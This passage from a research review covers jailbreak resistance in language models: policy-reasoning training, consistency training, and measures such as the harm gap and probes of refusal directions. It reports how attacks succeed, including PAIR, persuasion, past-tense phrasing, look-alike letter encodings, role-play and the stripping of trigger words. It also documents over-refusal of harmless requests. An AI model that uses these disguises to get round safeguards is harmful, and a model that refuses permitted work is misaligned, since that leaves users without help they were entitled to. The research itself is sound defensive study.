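| Request | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
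| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Across the four disguises, reasoning training lowered attack success by an average of 45 points for the 8B model and 54 points for the 70B model. The researchers found similar reductions for templates and Self Cipher when they repeated the training with Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. The reasoning-trained models did worst on persuasion and the past tense. These two disguises leave the request easy to read but make it look more acceptable, so a model can understand the request and still misjudge it.

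The researchers also ran an ablation on the 8B model with the small training set, removing parts of the guidelines to see what each contributed. Step-by-step reasoning alone cut compliance with Self Cipher from 50% to 2.5%, but cut compliance with jailbreak templates only from 31.5% to 30%. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered the template figure to 11%, and requiring the final answer to take account of the scores lowered it to 4.5%. In one published example, a model without this last requirement gave its own draft the lowest possible safety score, 0.0, but still produced the harmful answer.

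The quality of the reasoning also matters. When a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training examples in place of GPT-4o, the resulting 8B model complied with 18% of plain harmful requests and 64% of past-tense ones, both worse than with direct-refusal training. Adding ten general considerations to the guidelines, including the user's intent, historical context and the law, reduced these figures to 2% and 34%. With GPT-4o as the writer, the same additions cut compliance with requests that used persuasion from 44% to 30%. Reasoning training therefore doesn't always improve results, and it seems to help more when the examples include reasoning about a request's purpose.

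Wang and colleagues also tried PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. With up to 60 attempts per request, PAIR succeeded on 96% of requests against the refusal-trained 8B model and 68% against the reasoning-trained one. Most successful attacks used invented roles or scenarios, so the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to stay alert to safety even in virtual situations. The success rate then fell to 14% against the reasoning-trained 8B model and to 4% against the 70B version, but stayed at 96% against the refusal-trained 8B model.

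This may be the study's most useful result for anyone interested in policies, because only the models that reasoned could make much use of a new rule. But the researchers wrote the rule after seeing which attacks worked, so PAIR was no longer an unfamiliar disguise. A rule like this could also make a model refuse harmless fiction, and they don't report testing for this.

The evidence on over-refusal is thin. The reasoning-trained 8B model answered 92% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 95% for Meta's chat version of Llama and 88% for GPT-4o, so it doesn't refuse everything, at least in plain English. But there is no XSTest score for the refusal-trained copy, and none of the harmless questions were disguised, so the harm gap can't be calculated for any of the four disguises.

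The reasoning-trained copy writes out its reasoning during the test, but it also learned from far more text per harmful request, and that text contains GPT-4o's judgements about safety. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the richer training examples, even if the reasoning written during the test contributed little.

### Resistance without reasoning about a policy

If direct refusals fail because disguised requests look different inside the model, developers could try to fix that without training the model to reason. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations in ways that push it towards harmful answers, then trains it to behave safely anyway. Representation rerouting trains a model so that starting to handle harmful content disrupts its internal processing and leaves it unable to continue.

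Wang and colleagues compared these methods with their own on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Reasoning training cut the model's compliance with past-tense requests from 21% to 6%, but with persuasion requests only from 32% to 26%. Released models trained with the other two methods complied with 2% of past-tense requests and 2% to 4% of persuasion requests. The model trained with latent adversarial training answered only 80% of XSTest's harmless questions. The rerouted model answered 99%, but its training had included XSTest. The researchers also trained their own rerouted model, which complied more often than the released one, with 13% of past-tense requests and 12% of persuasion requests. Combining rerouting with reasoning lowered those rates to 3% and 8%, so the two approaches may fix partly different failures.

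Meta's chat model had no training in safety reasoning, yet before any extra training it complied with just 2% of jailbreak templates and no Self Cipher requests. A base model trained to reason on 5,000 harmful instructions did about as well. Meta's training was much more extensive and may have included similar jailbreaks. Still, the direct refusals in the main experiment were a weak baseline, and the safest conclusion is that reasoning makes better use of a small number of examples.

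Consistency training, another alternative, trains a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two identical copies of a model. The teacher copy stays fixed and sees the plain harmful request, which it normally refuses. The student copy sees the disguised version and writes an answer. For each token *y*ₜ of that answer, the researchers compute

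δₜ = log π_student(*y*ₜ | disguised request, earlier tokens) − log π_teacher(*y*ₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)

where π is the probability that each copy gives to the token. If the student starts to comply, the teacher gives its words a very low probability, δₜ is large, and training makes those words less likely. No one has to write a policy or an example of good reasoning. In terms of the bound, the method aims to make the gap between plain and disguised requests disappear from the model's behaviour.

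Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests paired with PAIR disguises and tested on 100 different requests. They also trained a separate attacker against each finished model, and the models resisted about 99% of these attacks. An older version of the method, which fine-tunes the student on refusals collected in advance, did worse. It is unclear by how much, because the abstract gives 87% as its rate of successful defence, while the introduction gives 87% as the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

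Two of the three models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, were reasoning models, so this result is about training without a policy, not about models without reasoning. The disguises in training and testing were of the same kind. An adaptive attacker makes that less of a problem, but the 99% figure still doesn't measure how the models would treat a cipher or a poem. The jailbreak training pairs were all harmful, so a model could in principle learn to refuse any request set in a fictional scene. The three capability benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics and following instructions, would not detect this.

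### STAR-1: a thousand examples with a policy

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a public set of training examples that reason about a written safety policy, for use with models that can already reason. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They then wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and used GPT-4o to sort the instructions into categories. DeepSeek-R1 received each instruction with the matching policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer.

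Most of the work was filtering the examples. GPT-4o scored each one on whether it was safe, whether it used only the relevant rules, and whether its reasoning was sound. Of these, 2,368 scored ten out of ten on all three, and the researchers selected 1,000 of them, balanced across sources and categories. The method resembles the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning that follows it.

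Researchers fine-tuned five reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The average share of safe answers across four tests rose by 40 percentage points, while average scores in mathematics, coding and science dropped by about one point. On WildJailbreak, a test of 250 disguised harmful requests, the 8B model's share of safe answers rose from 53% to 93%.

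The gain seems to depend on careful filtering as well as on the policy. The researchers also trained two of the models on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, an earlier set whose reasoning doesn't cite policies. These models had average safety scores of 66% and 67%, compared with 76% and 84% when trained on lower-rated STAR-1 examples, and 90% and 93% when trained on the final 1,000 STAR-1 examples. SafeChain also differs from STAR-1 in its requests and filtering, so the gap between SafeChain and the lower-rated STAR-1 examples can't be attributed entirely to the policy.

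The most relevant experiment trained models on the same 1,000 requests and answers, with and without the reasoning. On WildJailbreak, three reasoning models gave safe answers less often when trained without the reasoning, by 10 to 22 percentage points. Three ordinary chat models gave safe answers more often when trained without it, by 3 to 12 points. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answered safely 99.6% of the time after training without reasoning and 87.2% after training with it.

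Different starting points may explain why this result seems to contradict the Llama experiment with direct refusals. Wang, Qin and colleagues began with base models that had no habit of refusing. Meta and Qwen had already trained these chat models to refuse at the start of a reply, and learning to write a long analysis first may have disrupted that habit. Wang, Tu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Conversely, deleting the reasoning from a reasoning model's training examples means they no longer match how it normally answers. So each result may partly reflect how well the training examples matched the format the model was used to.

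STAR-1 also increased over-refusal. Two of the trained models answered only 69% of the harmless questions in XSTest on average. Adding 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones to the training data raised this to 78%, but the average safety score fell from 94% to 90%. Reasoning about a policy didn't remove the trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, at least when nearly all the training examples ended in refusals.

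### Rules against cases

A safety policy can be a list of rules or a set of worked examples. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, borrowing the legal distinction between statutes, which state general rules, and precedents, which show how courts applied them.

The first test changed only the prompt. Two Llama chat models and a reasoning model, Deepthought-8B, received either a detailed rulebook covering twelve categories of harm or a short, general instruction with illustrative cases, and were told to reason about this material before answering. On plain harmful requests, the rulebook made little difference to the Llama models, which already refused nearly all of them. Under the PAIR attack, the rulebook raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 44% with no safety prompt to 78%, but lowered Deepthought-8B's from 84%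 to 56%. It made all three models less helpful on harmless questions.

Cases did better than rules against both attacks in the study, for all three models. But with cases in its prompt, Llama 3 8B still complied with 72% of PAIR requests, far more than with no safety prompt. The rules can't be the main cause of that increase. It seems more likely that telling a chat model to analyse a request first weakens its trained tendency to refuse at once, which fits the STAR-1 results.

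Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 500 harmful requests in three ways: with direct refusals, reasoning over rules, and reasoning over cases. The table shows attack success after fine-tuning under PAIR and under a persuasion attack that misrepresents the request's purpose.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, persuasion | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, persuasion |
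| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| Direct refusals | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Reasoning over rules | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Reasoning over cases | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

Training on direct refusals led to lower attack success than training to reason over rules in all four comparisons, and lower than training to reason over cases in three of them. Judged by attack success alone, this is evidence against policy reasoning. But Jin and colleagues found that training on direct refusals made the models much less helpful on XSTest, while reasoning training reduced helpfulness less. The lower attack success may therefore come partly from refusing more requests of every kind. Testing the models on harmless requests in PAIR and persuasion form would show how much.

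Two differences may explain why cases had a consistent but mostly small advantage over rules. Rules have to name harms in advance, so a model that matches requests to them may let through an unlisted harm or refuse a harmless request that contains a suspicious word. Jin and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to "eliminate" jobs at their company. A case shows which facts mattered and how they led to the decision. For example, a model might study a case where someone asked how to break a bicycle lock for a short story, and the decision depended on the fact that the method would work just as well on a real bicycle. Unlike a rule against helping with bicycle theft, that reason also applies to a request about a character in a crime novel who wants to cut down a stop sign, even though the two requests share few words.

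The experiment does not prove this explanation, because the material with cases was also shorter and more general than the rulebook and may have been easier for a model to follow. The ten considerations in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* contained no cases but also improved results. They were questions to consider about any request rather than lists of forbidden topics, so generality may be what helps, and cases may be one way of achieving it.

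Jin and colleagues' final method, case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), adds reinforcement learning. A model gets a reward of −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing after any reasoning. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original model. Llama 3 8B's compliance fell to 20% under PAIR and 8% under persuasion, while the share of XSTest's harmless questions it answered rose from 88% to 89%. This is the study's best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. However, the main results include no model trained by reinforcement learning on rules or on direct refusals, so the improvement may owe more to the reinforcement learning than to the cases. The method also helped Deepthought-8B much less, and that model still complied with 76% of PAIR requests.

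### What small models keep from before

OpenAI can have a capable model write its own training examples, but most open versions of deliberative alignment train a smaller model on a larger model's reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang tested how well this works with seven teacher models and six students, using the pool of 41,000 requests from which *STAR-1* was drawn. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training requests, but their students were not reliably safer. Some strong teachers got poor results with particular students, even after reinforcement learning. The harm from weak teachers was clearer, as the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, lost about half of its general ability after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

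The students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. This is much better evidence of unused ability than one refusal in 128, though these models had already learned to reason about safety.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers ran each answer through both the trained student and the original model it started from, and compared their internal states at the last token. The states were more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The researchers take this to mean that unsafe answers come from behaviour left over from the original model. They then picked, from eight answers, the one for which the two models' states differed most. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% compared with a single answer, depending on the test,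 while picking at random made almost no difference. The method also made the models somewhat less accurate on mathematics and general knowledge.

The similarity between unsafe answers and the original model's behaviour is a correlation, and might arise simply because both are ordinary helpful replies. But using this similarity to choose answers did almost nothing for models with ordinary instruction training, so the split between old and new behaviour seems specific to models that learned safety reasoning from a teacher. The split persisted after reinforcement learning, when choosing answers this way still cut attack success by 22% to 48%.

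Even so, the students were harder to jailbreak than the chat models they came from. Under a version of PAIR, attack success fell from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 68% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Pathmanathan and Huang did not train matching copies on direct refusals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reasoning rather than from the rest of the additional safety training.

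## Recognising harm or refusing the format

Most of the comparisons so far count only harmful answers to disguised requests, so a model could score well either by recognising the harm or by refusing everything in that form. A model that refuses everything in look-alike letters (Cyrillic characters in place of the Latin ones they resemble) might refuse both the stop-sign question and a question about which tools are needed to put a stop sign up.

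Most tests use only harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the text of a request. In only one, Handa and colleagues also applied the transformation to harmless requests and reported how often models wrongly treated them as unsafe. The highest rate was 40%, for gpt-oss-20b under one cipher. This is one of the few figures on how often a model trained with deliberative alignment over-refuses encoded text, but the test was hard because the harmless requests kept the alarming vocabulary of the harmful ones they came from.

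### The harm gap

In symbols, with *r* for the share of requests in a given form that a model refuses, the harm gap is

Δ = *r*_harmful − *r*_harmless

The gap is a model's refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one has a gap of 1, while a model that refuses everything or nothing has a gap of 0. The drop caused by a disguise is the gap in plain text minus the gap under the disguise. Both refusal rates still matter, since a gap of 0.61 could come from refusing 91% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, or from refusing 61% of harmful requests and no harmless ones.

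Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and its 100 harmless requests, each paired with a harmful one on the same subject, such as defamation. Each model received every request in plain text, in plain text inside a template announcing that the request is encoded, and in look-alike letters inside that template. The table compares the first and last conditions.

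| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, plain | Harmless, encoded | Gap, plain | Gap, encoded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |

Under the encoding, Llama refuses 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depend on harm. Qwen refuses slightly fewer harmful requests than Llama, but it keeps three quarters of the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Mistral goes from refusing 38% of harmful requests to refusing 91%, but it also starts refusing most of the harmless ones. All four models would look safe if only the harmful requests were counted.

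The models could read the look-alike letters. When the researchers asked them to decode and restate the harmful requests, they succeeded 88% to 98% of the time. They did about as well on the harmless requests, except for Tülu, which did 10 points worse. However, the judge also counted replies as refusals if they repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two other AI models checked a sample from the study and judged that about half to two thirds of the refusals were replies of these kinds. Leaving out the replies that only repeated the request barely changed the gaps for look-alike letters, but some of the remaining refusals may be muddled answers.

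### The template, and a second encoding

The template mattered as much as the letters. When Llama received ordinary English inside a template saying that the text was encoded, it refused 83% of harmless requests, up from 10% without the template. This is a clear case of refusing the format, since there was nothing to decode. The template alone reduced Llama's gap from 0.83 to 0.16, which accounts for 0.67 of the total loss of 0.84 in that run. The template also accounts for most of Tülu's loss (0.28 of 0.37). It reduced Qwen's gap by only 0.02, while the letters reduced it by 0.25. Mistral's gap grew from 0.36 to 0.48 with the template, then fell to 0.27 with the letters.

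A second encoding, which used the bold mathematical letters in Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, gave different results. Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.18, compared with zero for look-alike letters. Qwen kept a gap of 0.77, nearly as large as in plain text, and Tülu had one of 0.38. Mistral refused everything, but it couldn't read the letters, so its refusals aren't evidence of how it judges harm. Llama's gap of zero is therefore specific to that model and look-alike letters, and other encodings may do less damage. The researchers tried seven encodings, and only these two passed their checks on more than one model. None of the four models could read Base64.

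### Better training that harmful requests do not reveal

Four models from different developers differ in too many ways to show what widens or narrows the gap. Tülu 3 allows a better comparison because its developers released a copy of the model after each training stage: supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

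The model refused 99% of harmful requests written in look-alike letters at the first stage and 94% at the last. Only five of the 100 verdicts changed, too few to rule out chance (*p* = 0.06). Its refusals of harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. The gap between the two refusal rates therefore rose by 0.26, from 0.20 to 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38 for the increase). A test with only harmful requests would have shown no clear change, or perhaps a slight decline, even though the model had become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

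The gap in plain text rose by almost the same amount, from 0.55 to 0.80. Encoding a request reduced the gap by 0.35 at the start of training and by 0.34 at the end, so training improved the model's judgement in both forms but did not help that judgement carry over from plain text to encoded requests. A policy-reasoning method can therefore raise the harm gap under a disguise just by improving the model generally. To support the claim that it helps with unfamiliar requests, the method would also have to reduce the loss caused by the disguise.

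These results cover only small models, very few encodings and 100 requests of each kind, and the researchers chose their thresholds on the same requests they report on. None of the models was trained to reason about a safety policy. Some developers might accept refusing every request written in look-alike letters, since few honest users write that way, but refusing every request in Tamil or verse would be much harder to defend.

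### When the request is unreadable

A falling harm gap shows that refusals no longer track whether a request is harmful, but it doesn't show why. The model may be unable to read the request, may read it without recognising the harm, or may recognise the harm and still not refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their models still represented harm internally when requests were encoded, but withdrew the result after realising that their measuring tool had partly learned to recognise individual requests.

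The clearest evidence on unreadable requests comes from guards, separate models that screen a request before the main model answers. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed guards in front of models that read both text and images, then sent harmful requests as text inside pictures. Guards that read only text blocked none of them. When the main model first transcribed the pictures, the same guards blocked 67% to 90%, so they could recognise the harm once they had the text.

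The price varied a great deal. Transcription raised Llama Guard 3's blocking of harmful requests by 70 percentage points and of harmless ones by 9. For another guard, WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points, so most of its gain came from blocking more of everything. (The harmless requests came from a test built to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably fare better.)

Decoding a disguised request can also make its harm harder to detect. WildGuard blocked 92% of harmful requests when it received the raw transcription, but only 42% when the main model had reworded it. The transcription kept 80% of the original request's content words, compared with 25% for the rewording. Guards blocked 97% of requests in plain text and 43% of the same requests hidden in program code, but only 18% to 27% after the main model had restated the code as a plain request. A chain of thought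 could lose the harmful detail in the same way if it loosely summarises a disguised request instead of copying it accurately.

Even good transcription did not make the system safe. *Blind, Not Weak* also considers an attacker who can choose the best of eleven disguises for each request. All 30 combinations of guard, main model and decoding method let that attacker's success rate exceed 40% or refused at least 70% of the harmless requests.

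### When the harm does not show

A harmful request can be readable and still not look harmful. Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that publicly available safety tests are full of "triggering cues", words with openly criminal or sensitive associations that few real attackers would use. They also found that more than 45% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used test, are almost identical to another request in it.

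A language model rewrote each request to remove those cues while keeping its aim and details, and ten models then received both versions. An attack with a rewritten request counted as successful only if the answer was unsafe with respect to the original aim and usable in the real world. Average attack success on AdvBench rose from 4% to 88%. It rose from 11% to 79% on HarmBench, another common test, and from 4% to 88% on StrongREJECT, which OpenAI used to test o1. Attack success against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the recent models tested, rose from 2% to 83% on AdvBench.

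The size of the effect suggests that many refusals depend on vocabulary. This fits the shortcut account of why direct refusals transfer badly, but the experiment can't establish that account. The rewriting also moved many requests into fictional settings, so softer wording may not explain the whole effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and judged the answers. The experiment included no matched harmless requests, and it doesn't show whether the models overlooked the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. The researchers also set reasoning to low or turned it off wherever they could, so the results don't show how a model would do if it reasoned at length.

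*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) made smaller changes to the requests and also examined the model's internals. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. For the stop sign, a blunt version might mention vandalism, and an indirect one might ask how such signs come off their posts. AI judges and human annotators checked that the aim stayed the same. Given eight attempts at each version, Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

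Karne tested whether indirect requests were just milder ones that deserved an answer by having two AI graders judge each answer as a reply to the original request. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered in a softer version, 297 (86%) got at least one answer that both graders called harmful.

Karne then measured how far the model's internal state at the end of the request pointed in the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Scores are in units of the standard deviation among ordinary harmless requests. Requests that the model refused scored between 3.1 and 4.9 on average, with blunter requests scoring higher, while those it answered scored between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level of bluntness. The 344 requests scored 3.8 units lower in the version the model answered than in the blunt version. The model seems to have represented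 the answered versions as less harmful, although their aim had not changed.

Guards had the same weakness, and Karne's results again show why training needs harmless examples. After training on harmful requests at all three levels, a guard caught 98% of the harmful indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests, up from under 1%, because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a warning sign. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels to its training reduced those false flags to 1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful ones.

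### When the model registers harm and answers anyway

This last failure is possible only if a model represents harm separately from its tendency to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that chat models do. They compared the models' internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, a few formatting tokens later. At the end of the request, the states for harmful requests were similar whether or not the model went on to refuse. Just before the reply, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the state for a harmful request it would accept resembled the state for a harmless one.

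The researchers took the average difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests at the first place as a harmfulness direction, and found a refusal direction at the second. Adding either direction to the internal states for a harmless request made the model refuse it. To tell the two apart, they appended a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good causal evidence that the directions do different things.

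Jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. They suggest using this signal to screen requests. On persuasion attacks against a Qwen2 model, such a screen was 75% accurate, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3. But when Karne rebuilt the screen for Gemma, it caught only 24% of the indirect requests that the model answered, because softer wording had weakened the harmfulness signal.

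Role-play is the best-studied case in which that signal survives. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed harmful requests and matched harmless ones inside four role-play prompts. Across four open models, refusal of harmful requests fell from between 41% and 99% to at most 10%. The researchers then measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests was left. If **r** is the average difference without role-play and **δ** the average difference with it, the score is

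ρ = ⟨**δ**, **r**⟩ / ‖**r**‖²

A score of 1 means the original difference is still there at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains. When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, three models scored 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When they still refused, they scored 0.26 to 0.30 at the start of the reply. So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but much less of that distinction remained at the start of the reply when role-play succeeded.

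Interventions support a causal interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) with outputs recorded when the prompt had no fictional scenario. Harmful compliance on 258 requests set aside for testing fell by 56 points, although the prompt still contained the scenario. A cruder intervention, which shifted the model's whole internal state towards its average for prompts without the scenario, also restored refusals but raised refusal of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The researchers don't claim to have found the full mechanism, and their tests of how the components connect were inconclusive.

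Under role-play, Qwen3-14B complied with 97% of harmful AdvBench requests with its thinking mode off and 91% with it on. On HarmBench, it complied with 88% in both modes. Thinking not directed at safety evidently does little to make the model refuse these prompts. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the thinking mode had a larger token allowance and the internal measurements were taken before the reasoning started. The prompts also gave the model no policy to consult.

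*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a similar failure later in the process. In some poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal refusal signal is about as strong during the reasoning as in well-aligned models, but drops as the reasoning ends. *HARC* (2026) offers a possible fix that doesn't involve reasoning, which is to fine-tune a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions.

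### What reasoning could repair

Reasoning is most likely to help when a model can decode a request in several steps but not at a glance. Writing the decoded text into the chain of thought helps the model in the same way that transcription helped the guards. Reasoning can't help when the model can't read the encoding, as with Mistral and the bold letters. The guard results suggest that it will also make models refuse some additional harmless requests.

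Reasoning about a policy could also help when soft wording hides the harm, provided that the model considers what its answer would enable instead of matching words to a list. One of the guards in Karne's study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, reasons over a written policy, and its verdicts depended least on wording. It flagged 59% of indirect requests and 76% of blunt ones, whereas Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% and 94%. Among the indirect requests that Gemma answered, it caught 55%, compared with 4% to 47% for the other three text guards. But it caught only 39% of the directly worded requests that Gemma answered, while two of the others caught about 70%. It is also many times larger than the 8-billion-parameter guards. Policy reasoning may have made its verdicts less dependent on wording without making them more accurate overall.

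When a model already recognises that a request is harmful, further analysis of the request adds little, and reasoning has to change how the model responds. A rule that fiction doesn't excuse real instructions might do that, because it gives the model a reason to refuse that still applies inside the story. Chowdhury and colleagues' results don't rule this out, but they show that ordinary thinking is not enough. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the text of the reasoning influences whether a model refuses, so such a rule could work.

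### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures the harm gap under an unseen encoding both with and without policy reasoning. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) comes closest. It found that attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that layered two or more ciphers succeeded more often with reasoning on than off, but that test used only harmful requests.

A proper test would train two copies of a base model on the same harmful and harmless requests in plain English, one to answer or refuse directly and the other to reason over a written policy first. A third copy, trained to reason about safety without a policy, would show whether the policy itself matters. At test time, the policy-trained copy would also respond to some requests without reasoning first, to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of richer training examples.

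The encoding should be a random letter substitution invented for the experiment, so that it can't have appeared in anyone's safety data. All the copies would learn to read it from harmless text, and the experimenter would check that they decode harmful and harmless requests equally well. Each copy would then receive both kinds of request in plain text, in the template alone and in the encoding. The result of interest is

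benefit = (Δ_plain − Δ_encoded)_direct − (Δ_plain − Δ_encoded)_reasoning

Suppose the encoding reduces the direct copy's gap from 0.80 to 0.30 and the reasoning copy's from 0.85 to 0.70. The direct copy loses 0.50 and the reasoning copy loses 0.15, so reasoning has preserved an extra 0.35 of the gap. If the reasoning copy's gap fell to 0.35 instead, it would also have lost 0.50, and its slightly higher scores would reflect better judgement in general, as with Tülu.

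The chains of thought would help explain any failures. A wrong decoding suggests that the model misread the request, a correct decoding with no mention of harm suggests that it didn't recognise the harm, and a harmful answer after naming the harm suggests that it recognised the harm but failed to refuse. These explanations would be provisional, because written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer.

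The test would need more requests than Zhang and colleagues used. With 100 requests of each kind and refusal rates of around 90% and 30%, the difference between two harm gaps has a margin of error of about 0.15. With 500 of each, the margin falls to about 0.07. The extra requests would take little computing time, since Zhang and colleagues ran a full set of conditions in 20 to 75 minutes per model on a single graphics processor. Training the copies would take most of the computing time.

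## Whether the written reasoning makes the decision

When a model's chain of thought recalls a rule and ends in a refusal, the reasoning may have led to the refusal, or it may only justify an outcome that was already settled when the model finished reading the request. The difference matters for disguised requests because when a disguise misleads the model at first, reasoning helps only if it can still change the outcome.

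Two studies of open reasoning models seem to conflict on whether the written reasoning determines if a model refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could usually predict from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning whether it would refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues had models respond to the same request several times. They found that when the outcome varied, it depended largely on which chain of thought the model wrote.

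### Predicting the outcome from the first token

A language model turns each token it processes into a long list of numbers, its internal state at that point. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that researchers fit to these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

Here **h** is the internal state, and researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant *b* to fit examples whose outcomes they know. The probe does very little computation, so if it predicts well, the state must already contain information about the outcome in a simple form.

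Ri and colleagues fitted probes to Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model answered 2,500 harmful requests and 6,750 harmless ones, and four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The researchers then tested the probes on requests left out of the fitting.

The probes had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes' yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and non-refusals. The first word of the reasoning did not reveal the outcome, since probes given only that word scored close to 0.5 for three of the models and 0.6 for GPT-OSS-20B. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end.

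To see how much the later reasoning matters, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought per request, cut each one off at several points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the eight answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that refuse. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning, roughly what a 95-to-5 split would give.

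Some chains seem to change direction, for example by raising a safety concern after starting to plan an answer. Three AI models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither, and between 15% and 34% of chains contained at least one change. The researchers sampled 100 final answers before each change and 100 after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answers, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. With samples of this size, a shift of less than about 14 percentage points from even odds would usually not count as significant, so the test can miss real effects.

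The changes that did have a significant effect nearly always pushed the answer in the direction the text suggested. GPT-OSS-20B changed direction least often, 0.32 times per chain on average, but about 28% of its changes had a significant effect, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also found little real exploration. Current models rarely wrote unsafe reasoning, and when they did, they tended to give more harmful final answers instead of recovering. The paper likens the reasoning of models that stay safe throughout to a "rubber-stamp".

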